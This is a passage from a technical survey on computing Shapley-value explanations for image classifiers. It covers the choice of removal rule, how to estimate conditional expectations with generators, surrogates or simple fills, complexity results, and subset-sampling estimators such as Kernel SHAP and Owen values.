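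With a white or grey baseline, pixels of that colour get a score of zero instead. One solution is to average the scores over many baselines, which Sundararajan and Najmi suggest when no single baseline stands out. If the baselines are real images drawn at random, the averages are the Shapley values for marginal removal.

The same property can be useful if we choose the baseline deliberately. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age scores zero and all the attribution goes to features the applicant can change. For a medical image, using an earlier, aligned scan of the same patient as the baseline would limit the scores to what has changed since.

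Sundararajan and Najmi also object to both averaging rules on other grounds. Suppose the function is x + y, where the inputs are independent and each equals 1 or 2. If x is 2 in 10 percent of cases and y is 2 in 50 percent, then when both are 2, x scores 0.9 and y scores 0.5, even though x and y play the same role in the function. A baseline of 1 for each would give them both a score of 1. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value is farther from its average and so contributes more to an above-average output. That seems right for explaining why an image scored higher than a typical one. For comparing it with a particular image, the baseline rule is the natural choice.

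### Choosing the rule by the question

Chen and colleagues argue that no rule is right for every purpose. They describe marginal scores as "true to the model" and conditional scores as "true to the data". Lundberg and Lee, two of Chen's co-authors, joined Covert the same year in arguing that only conditional removal fits the axioms of probability.

In the first of their two main examples, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers of an online lender would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal score and by conditional score, and set up to ten of them, in ranked order, to their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's marginal score is the amount by which the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its average. But that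 amount is also what a rejected applicant wants to know. Changing a feature the model doesn't use would not help, even if its conditional score were high.

In the second example, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional score recovered more of the true 40 than ranking them by marginal score. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would not want to miss one just because the model had picked a correlated gene instead.

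However, the researchers got similar results from marginal scores by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the new model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So even when the question is about the data, it may be easier to change the model than the removal rule.

Chen and colleagues also show a case where credit for an ignored feature is informative. They trained a linear model without body mass index to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people in a US health survey. Body mass index still got sizeable conditional scores because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. If the missing feature were race or sex, such scores could reveal that a model depends on it indirectly. The scores could not establish whether that dependence was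 strong enough to matter, and Chen and colleagues note that simpler checks for correlation would also find the features that stand in for the missing one.

*Rational Shapley Values* similarly recommends marginal removal for questions about the model alone, where an impossible case such as a teenage grandmother does little harm, and conditional removal for questions about the wider system. Among later papers, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over which rule to use as ongoing, and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) finds none of the usual rules more broadly applicable than the others.

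The purpose of an explanation is a less clear guide to choosing a rule for images than for loans. Someone checking whether a network relies on water to recognise ducks is asking about the model, so the conditional score of 0.16 would mislead them. But the marginal score is calculated from pictures that jumble together pieces of ducks, ponds and kitchens, so it is useful for this purpose only if the network responds sensibly to such pictures. Calculating both scores helps. A patch with a high conditional score and a marginal score near zero is probably correlated with the evidence without being part of it. If the two scores are similar, the choice of rule matters less.

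### Two compromises

Some researchers have tried to combine the causal reading of marginal removal with the realism of conditional removal. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) do this in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* by multiplying the baseline rule by p, the probability density of the filled-in image:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) · p(x_S, b_rest)

An unrealistic image has a density close to zero, so the classifier's output for it has little effect on v. Yeh and colleagues prove that this v is the only one that meets a set of axioms covering both the model and the data. They call the resulting scores Joint Baseline Shapley.

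The drawback is that these scores divide up the output times the density rather than the output itself. In the duck example, we can use the share of images with each combination as the density: 0.45 for both patches, 0.45 for neither, and 0.05 for each patch alone. With a baseline that has neither patch, the duck scores 0.2 and the water 0.16. The water scores nearly as much as the duck because images with both patches are much more common than images with the duck alone.

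Yeh and colleagues tried the method on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Its scores concentrated on smaller areas than the other rules' scores did, such as an alligator's head instead of the whole animal. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels from 50 images, the baseline rule lowered the classifier's output the most. Joint Baseline Shapley most reduced the output times the density, which is the quantity it explains. Conditional removal came last on both measures, though its scores depended on a second network trained to estimate the conditional expectation.

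In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) give an extreme example of how multiplying a model by the data density can distort feature importance. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed, and the model is exp(x1²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x1, so the product depends only on x2. When they averaged over baselines drawn from the data, x1 scored zero at every point, although it is the only feature the model uses.

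Their own method, ManifoldShap, keeps the output as the thing to explain. It draws the missing features as in marginal removal but throws away any filled-in input that falls outside a chosen region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

If Z contains every possible input, this is marginal removal. As Z shrinks, the scores depend less on the model's outputs on unusual inputs, but they also differ more from the causal effects that marginal removal measures.

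Taufiq and colleagues tested this on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first. Marginal removal never ranked the unused feature above the used one. ManifoldShap ranked it higher for 4 percent of 500 points, the averaged version of Yeh and colleagues' method for about 20 percent, and conditional removal for more than 30 percent. Z held 99.9 percent of the data, so ManifoldShap excluded only the most unusual inputs.

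A stricter Z can change the result a lot. If Z excludes the two rare combinations in the duck example, a duck without water and water without a duck, either patch implies the other. ManifoldShap then gives each patch 0.2, which is even more credit for the water than under conditional removal. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure causal effects less accurately when realistic inputs fill only a small part of the space. Photographs are an extreme case. A strict test of realism would reject almost every splice of two photographs, and a lenient one would accept the images that the method is supposed to exclude.

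## Estimating the conditional expectation for images

Conditional removal requires E[f(X) | x_S] for every subset S we want to test. A vision transformer typically divides a 224 by 224 photograph into 196 patches, which gives about 10⁵⁹ subsets. Even when S contains only a few patches, almost no other images match x exactly on them, so any estimate has to rely on images that match only roughly.

A simple approach, used in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), is to find the k training examples closest to x on the visible features and take the missing features from them. For photographs, however, closeness in pixel values is a poor guide to content. A duck shifted slightly to the left can be farther from the original than a boat of the same colour. Most work on images uses one of three other approaches.

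| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative filling | the visible pixels | several completed images, whose classifier outputs we average | one run of the generator and one of the classifier per fill | unrealistic or unrepresentative fills, or too few of them |
| Surrogate | the visible pixels, with the rest masked | an estimate of v(S) | training for each classifier, then one run per subset | imperfect training |
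| Simple filling | the visible pixels and a fixed rule, such as grey or blur | one altered image, which we give to the classifier | one run of the classifier per subset | the classifier's response to the filling |

### Filling the gap with a generative model

A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. If it can also take the visible pixels into account, we can draw K versions u_1, …, u_K of the missing content and average the outputs:

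v(S) ≈ (1/K) Σ_k f(x_S, u_k)

An average over few fills varies noticeably from one set of fills to another. In the duck example, the outputs for images with water average 0.82 and have a standard deviation of 0.24, so an average of ten fills is typically off by about 0.08, and an average of 100 by about 0.02. More fills do not correct systematic differences between the model's fills and real images.

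Zintgraf and colleagues used a normal distribution, a very simple generative model that fills one patch from its border. Frye and colleagues wanted a model that could handle any subset of pixels, so they trained a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a complete image into a short code, 16 numbers for a handwritten digit, and its decoder turns codes back into images. They added a second encoder that receives only the visible pixels, with −1 in place of each hidden one, and outputs a distribution over the codes that might fit. Training improves the decoder's reconstructions and makes the two encoders' outputs more similar. To fill in the hidden pixels, we draw a code from the second encoder's distribution and decode it.

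This model describes the data, not the classifier, so we can reuse it for any classifier of the same kind of image. But the decoder draws each pixel independently once the code is fixed, so any detail the code misses turns into noise. For digits, the second encoder's distribution also has only one peak. If the visible pixels fit a 4 and a 9 equally well, that peak may have to cover the codes in between, which could decode to neither digit.

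For photographs, researchers have used inpainting networks, which learn to complete pictures with holes in them. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same conditional expectation as SHAP. The method searches for the smallest region that keeps the classifier's log-odds high when an inpainter fills in the rest, and does not calculate Shapley values. The search takes about a minute per photograph on one GPU.

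They compared three fills that ignore which pixels are visible (the average colour, a blur and random colours) with three that use the visible pixels. On 1,971 photographs, the regions found with the strongest inpainting network had the smallest share outside a box drawn around the object. This suggests fewer stray marks, but the measure would also penalize a correct explanation of a classifier that relies on the background. For a variational autoencoder, the average fill worked better than random draws. Zhou and Kainz used the average fill as a shortcut.

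*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, by Agarwal and Nguyen, uses an inpainter that takes 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor. At that speed, testing 2,000 subsets with ten fills each would take 67 minutes for one photograph.

That inpainter returns only one fill for each gap, so there is nothing to average. If an inpainter always added the most likely content, in the duck example it would add a duck to every picture with water. This would make v for the water 0.9 instead of 0.82 and raise the water's SHAP value from 0.16 to 0.20, even though each fill looked realistic.

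Diffusion models can produce many different fills by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. RePaint, which uses such a model to fill gaps, puts the original visible pixels back at every step, with a matching amount of noise, so only the gap changes freely. As *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) describes, RePaint also adds noise back and repeats each step, 20 times by default, to make the fill match the visible pixels. With 250 steps, one fill would take 5,000 runs of the network.

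Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, combine diffusion with a Shapley-style division of credit for classifiers that take both an image and a text. They generate a similar image and text that change the prediction, then measure the effect of restoring the original image, the original text or both. They do not claim to sample from the exact conditional distribution, because their search favours candidates that lower the probability of the predicted class. In the duck example, such a search would look for the rare pictures with water and no duck, where the output is 0.1. Finding them can show what would change the prediction, but it does not estimate the conditional expectation of 0.82 that SHAP requires.

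### How a generator's errors change the scores

In the duck example, suppose a generator adds a duck to a share q of the pictures in which only the water is visible. Then v for the water is 0.1 + 0.8q. If the other values of v are correct, the water's score is 0.4q − 0.2.

| Share of fills with a duck | v(water) | Score of the duck | Score of the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
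| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The classifier is the same in every row. In the last row, the water appears to count against "duck" only because the generator never produces ducks.

The training data can cause errors like this. *IBO* (2024) trained a diffusion model only on normal tissue so that it would replace tumours in microscope images with healthy tissue, as a way to test explanations. As an estimate of the conditional expectation, this corresponds to the last row of the table. The model fills the gap with healthy tissue even when the surrounding tissue makes a tumour very likely, so the tumour gets too much credit and its surroundings too little. *IBO* also found that fills could match the neighbouring texture without fitting the rest of the image.

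Errors also depend on how much of the picture is visible. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid the birds in 50 photographs, their inpainter produced realistic backgrounds. When they hid the backgrounds instead, the inpainter added feathers and beaks there, because it had not been trained to complete a scene around an object. These errors matter more for SHAP than for a method that hides one patch at a time, because the Shapley formula gives nearly empty images as much weight as nearly complete ones.

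Newer generators have similar limits. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tests heat maps by replacing parts of photographs using Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. It replaces at most half the image, because the generator often adds another object when the gaps are larger. It replaces 16-pixel patches because the generator handles scattered single pixels poorly. It also leaves out classes that the generator cannot draw well. A SHAP calculation can use patches, but it cannot leave out all the subsets that hide most of the image.

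### Training a surrogate on masked images

A surrogate is a second network, g, that estimates v(S) without filling in the hidden pixels. It receives a partly masked image and predicts the classifier's output for the complete one. To train it, we take an image x, calculate f(x), hide a random set of features, and adjust g to reduce the squared error (f(x) − g(x_S))². Many different images can share the same visible pixels, so the expected squared error is lowest when g predicts the average of their outputs.

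That compromise is the conditional expectation. Let m = E[f(X) | x_S], and let g be the surrogate's prediction for these visible pixels. Writing f(X) − g as (f(X) − m) + (m − g) and squaring gives

E[(f(X) − g)² | x_S] = E[(f(X) − m)² | x_S] + (m − g)²

The cross term, 2(m − g) · E[f(X) − m | x_S], is zero because m is the average of f(X). The first term on the right does not depend on g, and the second is smallest when g = m. For an image with water, predicting 0.82 gives an average squared error of 0.0576, compared with 0.064 for predicting 0.9 and 0.16 for predicting 0.5, the value under marginal removal.

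Since probabilities and log-odds give different averages, we should train the surrogate on whichever scale we want to explain.

#### How far off the estimates are

The same formula can be used to compare estimators, even when we do not know m. Frye and colleagues calculated the average squared error for marginal removal, their variational autoencoder and a surrogate. They used several datasets, including the survey about drug use and a set of handwritten digits:

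| Data | Marginal removal | Variational autoencoder | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

Even a perfect estimator has some error, because the visible features do not fully determine the output. The drug survey has few enough features that Frye and colleagues could calculate this minimum error from matching cases. Subtracting it from each method's error and taking the square root gives a typical error in v of 0.02 for the surrogate, 0.10 for the autoencoder and 0.14 for marginal removal.

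For the digits, the minimum is between zero and about 0.0121. The typical error is therefore at most 0.11 for the surrogate, between 0.12 and 0.16 for the autoencoder, and between 0.18 and 0.21 for marginal removal. These figures average over all ten classes, most of which usually have probabilities near zero, so errors for the class we want to explain may well be larger.

The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model runs as the autoencoder to reach the same precision, but each new classifier needs a new surrogate.

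#### Frye's digit experiment

Frye and colleagues then compared conditional and marginal heat maps for individual digits. The classifier was a fully connected network, and each pixel was either on or off. For each digit, the values in both maps summed to the same total. The conditional maps showed the pen strokes clearly and highlighted important blank areas. The marginal maps were fainter and more spread out.

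The researchers also measured how much revealing a pixel changed the classifier's output, depending on how many pixels were already visible. With marginal removal, the output changed mainly when most of the pixels were visible. Before that, the input was a jumble of two digits. With conditional removal, the output changed with far fewer pixels visible.

The sharper maps alone do not show that the conditional scores are more accurate, because nobody knows the correct score for each pixel. The result on subset size is stronger evidence because it shows that the marginal scores depended mostly on nearly complete digits.

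#### Surrogates for photographs

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses a surrogate to supply v when training another network that predicts all the scores at once. The classifier and surrogate were both ResNet-50 networks, and each image was divided into a 14 by 14 grid. Training the surrogate took 73 minutes for 9,469 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and about six hours for 50,000 smaller images. After that, computing each v(S) took a single run of the surrogate.

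Their method marks hidden pixels with a value that real pixels never take, so the surrogate can distinguish a hidden patch from a black one. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Like squared error, this divergence is smallest when the surrogate outputs the conditional expectation.

Jethani and colleagues also ran Kernel SHAP both with the surrogate and with zeros in place of hidden pixels. When they revealed the highest-scoring parts of the photographs first, accuracy averaged 0.82 with the surrogate's scores and 0.77 with the scores from zeros. When they hid those parts first, it averaged 0.61 and 0.68, so the surrogate's scores found informative regions better on both tests. However, the network used to measure accuracy had been trained on masked images much as the surrogate had, which probably favoured the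 surrogate's scores.

#### Vision transformers and masked training

Vision transformers can leave patches out even without a surrogate. Each layer updates a patch's representation with a weighted average of information from all the patches. A softmax computes the weights from scores, so if we set the hidden patches' scores to a very large negative number, their weights become zero and they have no effect.

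Jain and colleagues found that retraining a vision transformer with half the patches hidden made little difference, and concluded that retraining was unnecessary. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) found that this holds only while most of the image is visible. Covert and colleagues hid random patches and measured how far the output moved from the output for the whole image. Most methods did well without further training when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but when more were missing, the outputs of versions without this training moved further from the whole-image output.

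They then turned the networks into surrogates by fine-tuning them on masked images. They chose the number of patches to hide at random, so that nearly empty images were as common as nearly complete ones. The fine-tuned networks did best regardless of how many patches were missing. Replacing patches with zeros worked about as well as masking the attention, so the training seems to matter more than how the patches are hidden.

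The two groups also measured different things. Jain and colleagues mainly checked whether the network kept its label or chose a related one. SHAP requires the right probability, which should approach its average over all images as more of the picture is removed. A network that still confidently predicts "flatworm" when almost nothing is visible passes the first test but gives the wrong v.

One can also train the classifier on masked images from the start, so that no surrogate is needed. Its output for a masked image then approximates the probability of the correct label given the visible patches. A surrogate approximates the average output of an existing classifier, including its mistakes. The two outputs match if the classifier is perfect, but of these two methods, only the surrogate can be used to explain a network that is already trained.

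### Blur, grey and simple inpainting

In practice, many explanations use neither a generator nor a surrogate. The image tool in the SHAP software package fills hidden regions with a fixed colour, a blur, or one of two older inpainting algorithms, which extend the surrounding colours into the gap. Enouen and Liu (2025) note in *InstaSHAP* that baseline and marginal removal have been the easiest rules to use because they require almost no change to the original classifier.

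Simple fills can leave evidence of what was removed from an image. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the gaps in four ways and used a classifier to identify the species. The classifier was right on 92.3 percent of the original photographs.

| Filling | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting network | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

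The blur and grey fills left the outline of the bird visible. Noise removed the most evidence but looked nothing like a photograph, so a fill can produce a low figure without being realistic.

Across 2,000 photographs, the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32 after the entire photograph was blurred. If we use that blur for SHAP, v(nothing) is 0.32 on average, whereas the average output for one of 1,000 equally common classes would be about 0.001. Almost a third of the probability would therefore be included in the starting value and could not be credited to any patch.

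A fill can also lower the classifier's probability when the object is still visible. For a photograph of a freight car, the probability was 0.832. Greying out part of the car reduced it to 0.391, but greying out scattered parts of the background reduced it to 0.003, although the car was still there. With inpainting, the probability usually fell less. In a SHAP explanation with grey filling, patches of background could get high scores only because revealing them removes the grey.

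Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias and measured it on ImageNet photographs. When they blacked out half the patches, ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter blacked out, its predictions were already only weakly related to the original label, and they changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Retraining the network with half the patches hidden greatly reduced the bias, which fits the results for surrogates.

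They then produced LIME explanations for the same photographs using eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, explanations with different colours agreed on the most important regions barely more than random explanations did. Blacking out the top regions changed the network's label about as fast for random explanations as for real ones. These tests used LIME, but Kernel SHAP runs the classifier on similar images and gives more weight to nearly empty ones, so the bias could easily be worse.

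One possible remedy is to correct the network's outputs without changing the network. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer labels "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. Their method, MCal, replaces the raw scores z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. They fit W and b so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the label the network gave the complete image. They fit a separate correction for each share of hidden features, and with two classes each correction has only six numbers.

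On medical images, text and tables, MCal reduced missingness bias about as well as retraining the network, and sometimes better. But the measure of bias compares only how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and complete inputs. A classifier could match these frequencies and still be wrong about individual images, so a low bias does not show that v(S) is close to the conditional expectation.

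The choice of simple fill does not always matter. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) compared zeros with blurring in a method for explaining object detectors, and the results on two standard tests were nearly identical. However, both fills are unrealistic and could distort the explanation in similar ways.

### What comparisons on tables of data add

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), by Olsen and colleagues, is the most general comparison of estimators, and it uses tabular data. Some of the methods it compares sample the missing features and average the model's outputs, while others use regression to predict the output directly, as a surrogate does. With simulated tables, one can calculate the correct conditional expectations and check every method against them.

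Methods that assume a particular distribution were generally most accurate when the assumption was nearly right. When the distribution was unknown, generative models did well, and so did regression models similar in form to the model being explained. The regression methods were often slow to train but quick afterwards, and the sampling methods were the reverse. The package *shapr* (2025) makes conditional Shapley values available in R and Python.

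Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so the advice about assumed distributions helps little with images. The advice to choose a regression model similar to the one being explained is easier to follow. Jethani and colleagues used one ResNet-50 to imitate another, and Covert, Kim and Lee fine-tuned the classifier itself.

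## Computing the scores by sampling subsets and grouping pixels

With two or three patches, we can add up every term of the Shapley formula by hand. But a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, which form about 10¹⁵¹⁰⁴ subsets. Even if we divided it into 196 patches, running the classifier on all 10⁵⁹ subsets would take 3 × 10⁴⁸ years at a thousand runs per second. With 16 large patches, there are 65,536 subsets, which would take about a minute. In practice, people estimate the scores from a sample of subsets, score larger regions, or both.

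### Why there is no general shortcut

For some models, such as linear functions, a formula gives the SHAP values without going through the subsets. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) worked out which other models allow this by proving that, when features are independent, calculating the SHAP values and calculating the average output E[f(X)] are equally hard.

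Anyone who has the scores can easily get the average, because the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)]. Going the other way takes a trick. Suppose patch i matches our image with probability p_i, and let V_k be the sum of v(S) over all subsets of k patches. Now raise every p_i to (p_i + z)/(1 + z), where z is any positive number, and let E_z be the new average output. Then

(1 + z)^M · E_z = V_0 + V_1 z + V_2 z² + … + V_M z^M

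In the either-patch example, the right-hand side is 0.7 + 1.8z + 0.9z². If z is 1, each patch is present with probability 0.5, the average output is 0.85, and both sides equal 3.4. Each value of z gives one equation, so M + 1 different values are enough to find all the V_k. Doing this once with patch i fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent gives the patch's Shapley value. This takes 2M averages instead of 2^M values of v.

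The difficulty is then computing the average. Linear functions, decision trees and sums of trees have quick formulas for it. For a logistic regression that outputs a probability, the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to puzzles such as splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each unit of a neural network with sigmoid activations is a logistic regression, so the average is at least as hard to compute for these networks.

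Correlated features make the scores harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing them is NP-hard even for a function that returns one of its features, if the features follow a naive Bayes model, one of the simplest models with correlation. It is also #P-hard when the distribution is a list of examples. Each v(S) then takes only one pass through the list, but the number of subsets makes the computation hard.

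Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to the other removal rules in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. For decision trees and data given as a list of examples, marginal and baseline scores take polynomial time, while conditional scores are NP-hard. For neural networks, even the baseline rule is hard, although it needs only one classifier run per subset. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied binarized networks, whose numbers can take only two values, in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*. The calculation becomes tractable if the layer width is fixed, but it stays hard if only the number of layers is fixed. This helps little with photographs, since image networks have wide layers.

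All these results are about exact scores and the worst network of a given type. They leave room for good estimates.

### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling, the most direct way to estimate the Shapley value, follows its definition but averages each patch's changes in v over a random sample of orders instead of all of them.

Every order of the M patches starts at v(nothing) and ends at v(everything), so we compute those two values once and each order needs only M − 1 more. For 196 patches and 100 orders, that makes 19,502 values, including the two shared ones. If each value is an average over ten fills, the classifier has to run about 195,000 times. The changes along an order add up to f(x) − v(nothing), so the estimates have the right total however few orders we use.

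The estimates vary because a patch's effect depends on which patches were added before it. In the either-patch example, patch A's effect is either 0.2 or 0, depending on the order. The average over n orders is typically off by 0.1/√n, which is 0.01 for 100 orders, and halving the error takes four times as many orders. Random fills add more variation because each v is then also an estimate.

Following every order with its reverse removes much of the variation, because a patch that comes early in one order comes late in the other. In the medical case with three facts, the fever's true score is 0.072. A single order gives an estimate from 0.03 to 0.10, while averaging an order with its reverse gives 0.065 or 0.075. For the swab, averaging narrows the range from 0.79–0.88 to 0.835–0.845.

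Permutation sampling uses each value of v for at most two scores, those of the patch just revealed and the next one. The older method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko is less efficient because it draws a separate sample for every feature.

### Kernel SHAP as an estimator

Kernel SHAP uses every value of v for all the scores at once. It relies on the regression described earlier, whose solution is the Shapley values when we weight the subsets by the Shapley kernel:

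1. Calculate v(nothing) and v(everything).
2. Draw m subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to their kernel weights.
3. Calculate v for each of them.
4. Find the M scores that fit these values with the least squared error, among those that add up to v(everything) − v(nothing).

The subsets are drawn according to the kernel, so the fit in step 4 weights them equally. The method needs m + 2 values of v, and m can be only slightly larger than the number of patches. If v were exactly additive, even a sample that small would give the exact scores. The error comes from interactions, which an additive model cannot fit, so the scores vary with the subsets drawn.

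Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with Shapley sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of its 100. They tracked the estimated score of one feature for one input as the number of model runs grew, repeating the estimate 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP's estimate settled near its final value after fewer runs than Shapley sampling's. LIME's could settle on a different value, as we would expect from its different weighting.

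The comparison covers only two features and no images. Its version of Kernel SHAP used a lasso, which suits a tree that does not use 97 of its inputs. For handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples per picture, or about 64 for each of the 784 pixels.

#### Why complementary subsets help

Most implementations draw subsets in pairs, so that whenever they use S they also use its complement, the set of all patches outside S. To see why this works, we can split v into two parts:

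- odd part: ½[v(S) − v(complement of S)]
- even part: ½[v(S) + v(complement of S)]

The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. If adding patch i to S changes the even part by some amount, adding i to the set of all the other patches outside S changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. The Shapley formula weights both changes equally, so they cancel.

In the either-patch example, the odd part is −0.1 with nothing known, 0 with one patch and 0.1 with both. Each patch always adds 0.1 to the odd part, which is its Shapley value, and the interaction between the patches is entirely in the even part. Any other interaction between two patches is likewise entirely in the even part. When subsets are sampled in complementary pairs, the even part cancels in the regression, so these interactions no longer cause errors.

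*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proved a general version of this. Kernel SHAP with paired subsets gives exactly the same scores as a regression that uses the same subsets but adds a term for every pair of patches. With 196 patches, the larger regression would have 19,306 unknowns and need at least about that many subsets, while paired Kernel SHAP fits only 196 scores.

#### Estimators with guarantees

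Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities are a rule of thumb. With 196 patches, 17 percent of its draws show or hide just one patch, and only 0.17 percent show exactly half of them. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaces these probabilities with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row of data can influence a regression. A subset of s patches out of M has leverage score 1/C(M, s). The paper's method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size from 1 to M − 1 with equal probability, then a random subset of that size. It adjusts the weights in the fit to correct for the changed sampling, so it still estimates the Shapley values.

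They proved that a number of subsets proportional to M log M, plus a term proportional to M/ε, is enough for the following guarantee to hold with high probability. The squared error of the fit is at most 1 + ε times that of the best additive fit. For the scores themselves, this means

‖estimate − φ‖² ≤ ε · γ · ‖φ‖²

where ‖φ‖² is the sum of the squared scores and γ is the squared error of the best additive fit divided by the variance of the scores. The promise is therefore weak when strong interactions make γ large, or when all the patches have similar scores. In their experiments too, the error of every regression method grew with γ.

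Musco and Witter tested the method on eight tables of data, using boosted decision trees because exact scores are available for those. With ten subsets per feature, the mean squared error relative to ‖φ‖² on a dataset about crime in US communities was as follows:

| Method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, basic version | 0.118 |
| Kernel SHAP, as in the SHAP package | 0.023 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.014 |

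The package's version of Kernel SHAP draws complementary pairs of subsets and avoids drawing the same subset twice. Leverage SHAP had half that version's error, averaged over the datasets. However, pairing matters more than Leverage SHAP's new sampling probabilities. In separate tests, pairing cut the error by a factor of about four or more in every setting, and avoiding repeats made little difference when there were many features. Kernel SHAP now has some guarantees too, which Musco and Witter note were proved by Tyler Chen and colleagues in 2025.

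Fumagalli and colleagues went further and added terms for groups of three patches, then converted the fitted terms into Shapley values by dividing each equally among its patches. Their tests included images with 9 to 16 regions each, so that they could calculate the exact scores from all the subsets. Adding the three-way terms improved on paired Kernel SHAP. But the five datasets on which they report the best results of any method are all tables, and the gains were modest with 60 or more features. A photograph with 14 superpixels has 364 groups of three, while one with 196 patches has 1,235,780, far too many to fit. A rival method that fits boosted trees to the sampled values did about as well on most of the data but poorly on one artificial function.

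Two later methods keep the flexible model but fit only the odd part of v. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses polynomials with only odd terms, which halves the number of candidate terms. *ShapleyOG* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a model that predicts v for an untested subset from its values on similar ones, and constrains the predicted function to be odd.

All of these methods take v as given. If grey patches distort the classifier's output, they also distort the scores, and a better estimator only computes those scores faster.

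### Grouping pixels in a tree

The other way to save runs is to score fewer, larger features. If we cut a photograph into 50 superpixels, Kernel SHAP has to find 50 scores instead of 50,176. But if a superpixel covers both a duck's beak and some water, we cannot tell from its score which of them mattered. With a fixed set of superpixels, we also cannot correct a bad cut after seeing the scores.

We can group pixels into a tree of regions and refine it where it matters. The whole image splits into two regions, each of those into two more, and so on down to single pixels. In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced a version of the Shapley value for players in groups, which averages only over orders that keep each group together. For a tree, we toss a coin at each split to decide which half to reveal first, and reveal all of that half before any of the other.

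Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write this as a recursion. Let Q be the part of the image already revealed and T the region we are about to reveal. If T splits into T₁, which contains pixel i, and T₂, then

Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ Ω_i(Q, T₁) + ½ Ω_i(Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

If we leave T whole, its pixels share the change equally:

Ω_i(Q, T) = [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)] / |T|

Here |T| is the number of pixels in T. The calculation starts with Q empty and T as the whole image. The scores still add up to f(x) − v(nothing).

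#### How the grouping changes the scores

Owen values can differ from Shapley values even when we calculate them exactly, although they are often presented as approximations. Suppose three patches carry the same evidence, so that v is 0.7 when none of them is known and 0.9 when at least one is. In any ordering, only the first of the three patches gets credit.

| Tree | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
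|---|---|---|---|
| no grouping (Shapley value) | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| B and C grouped | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A and B grouped | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Every row uses the same classifier, photograph and removal rule, but A's score is twice as high in the second-to-last row as in the last. When B and C form a group, A comes first in half the orders instead of a third. Because the patches are interchangeable, their unequal scores break symmetry, which the Owen value requires only within groups and between whole groups.

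The tree doesn't change the scores if patches interact only in pairs, because each patch in a pair still comes first half the time. It can change them when three or more patches interact.

Leaving a region whole also changes the scores. If the classifier uses only some of its pixels, the ignored pixels still get the same score as the others, so the null-player axiom fails for single pixels.

#### Cost and adaptive splitting

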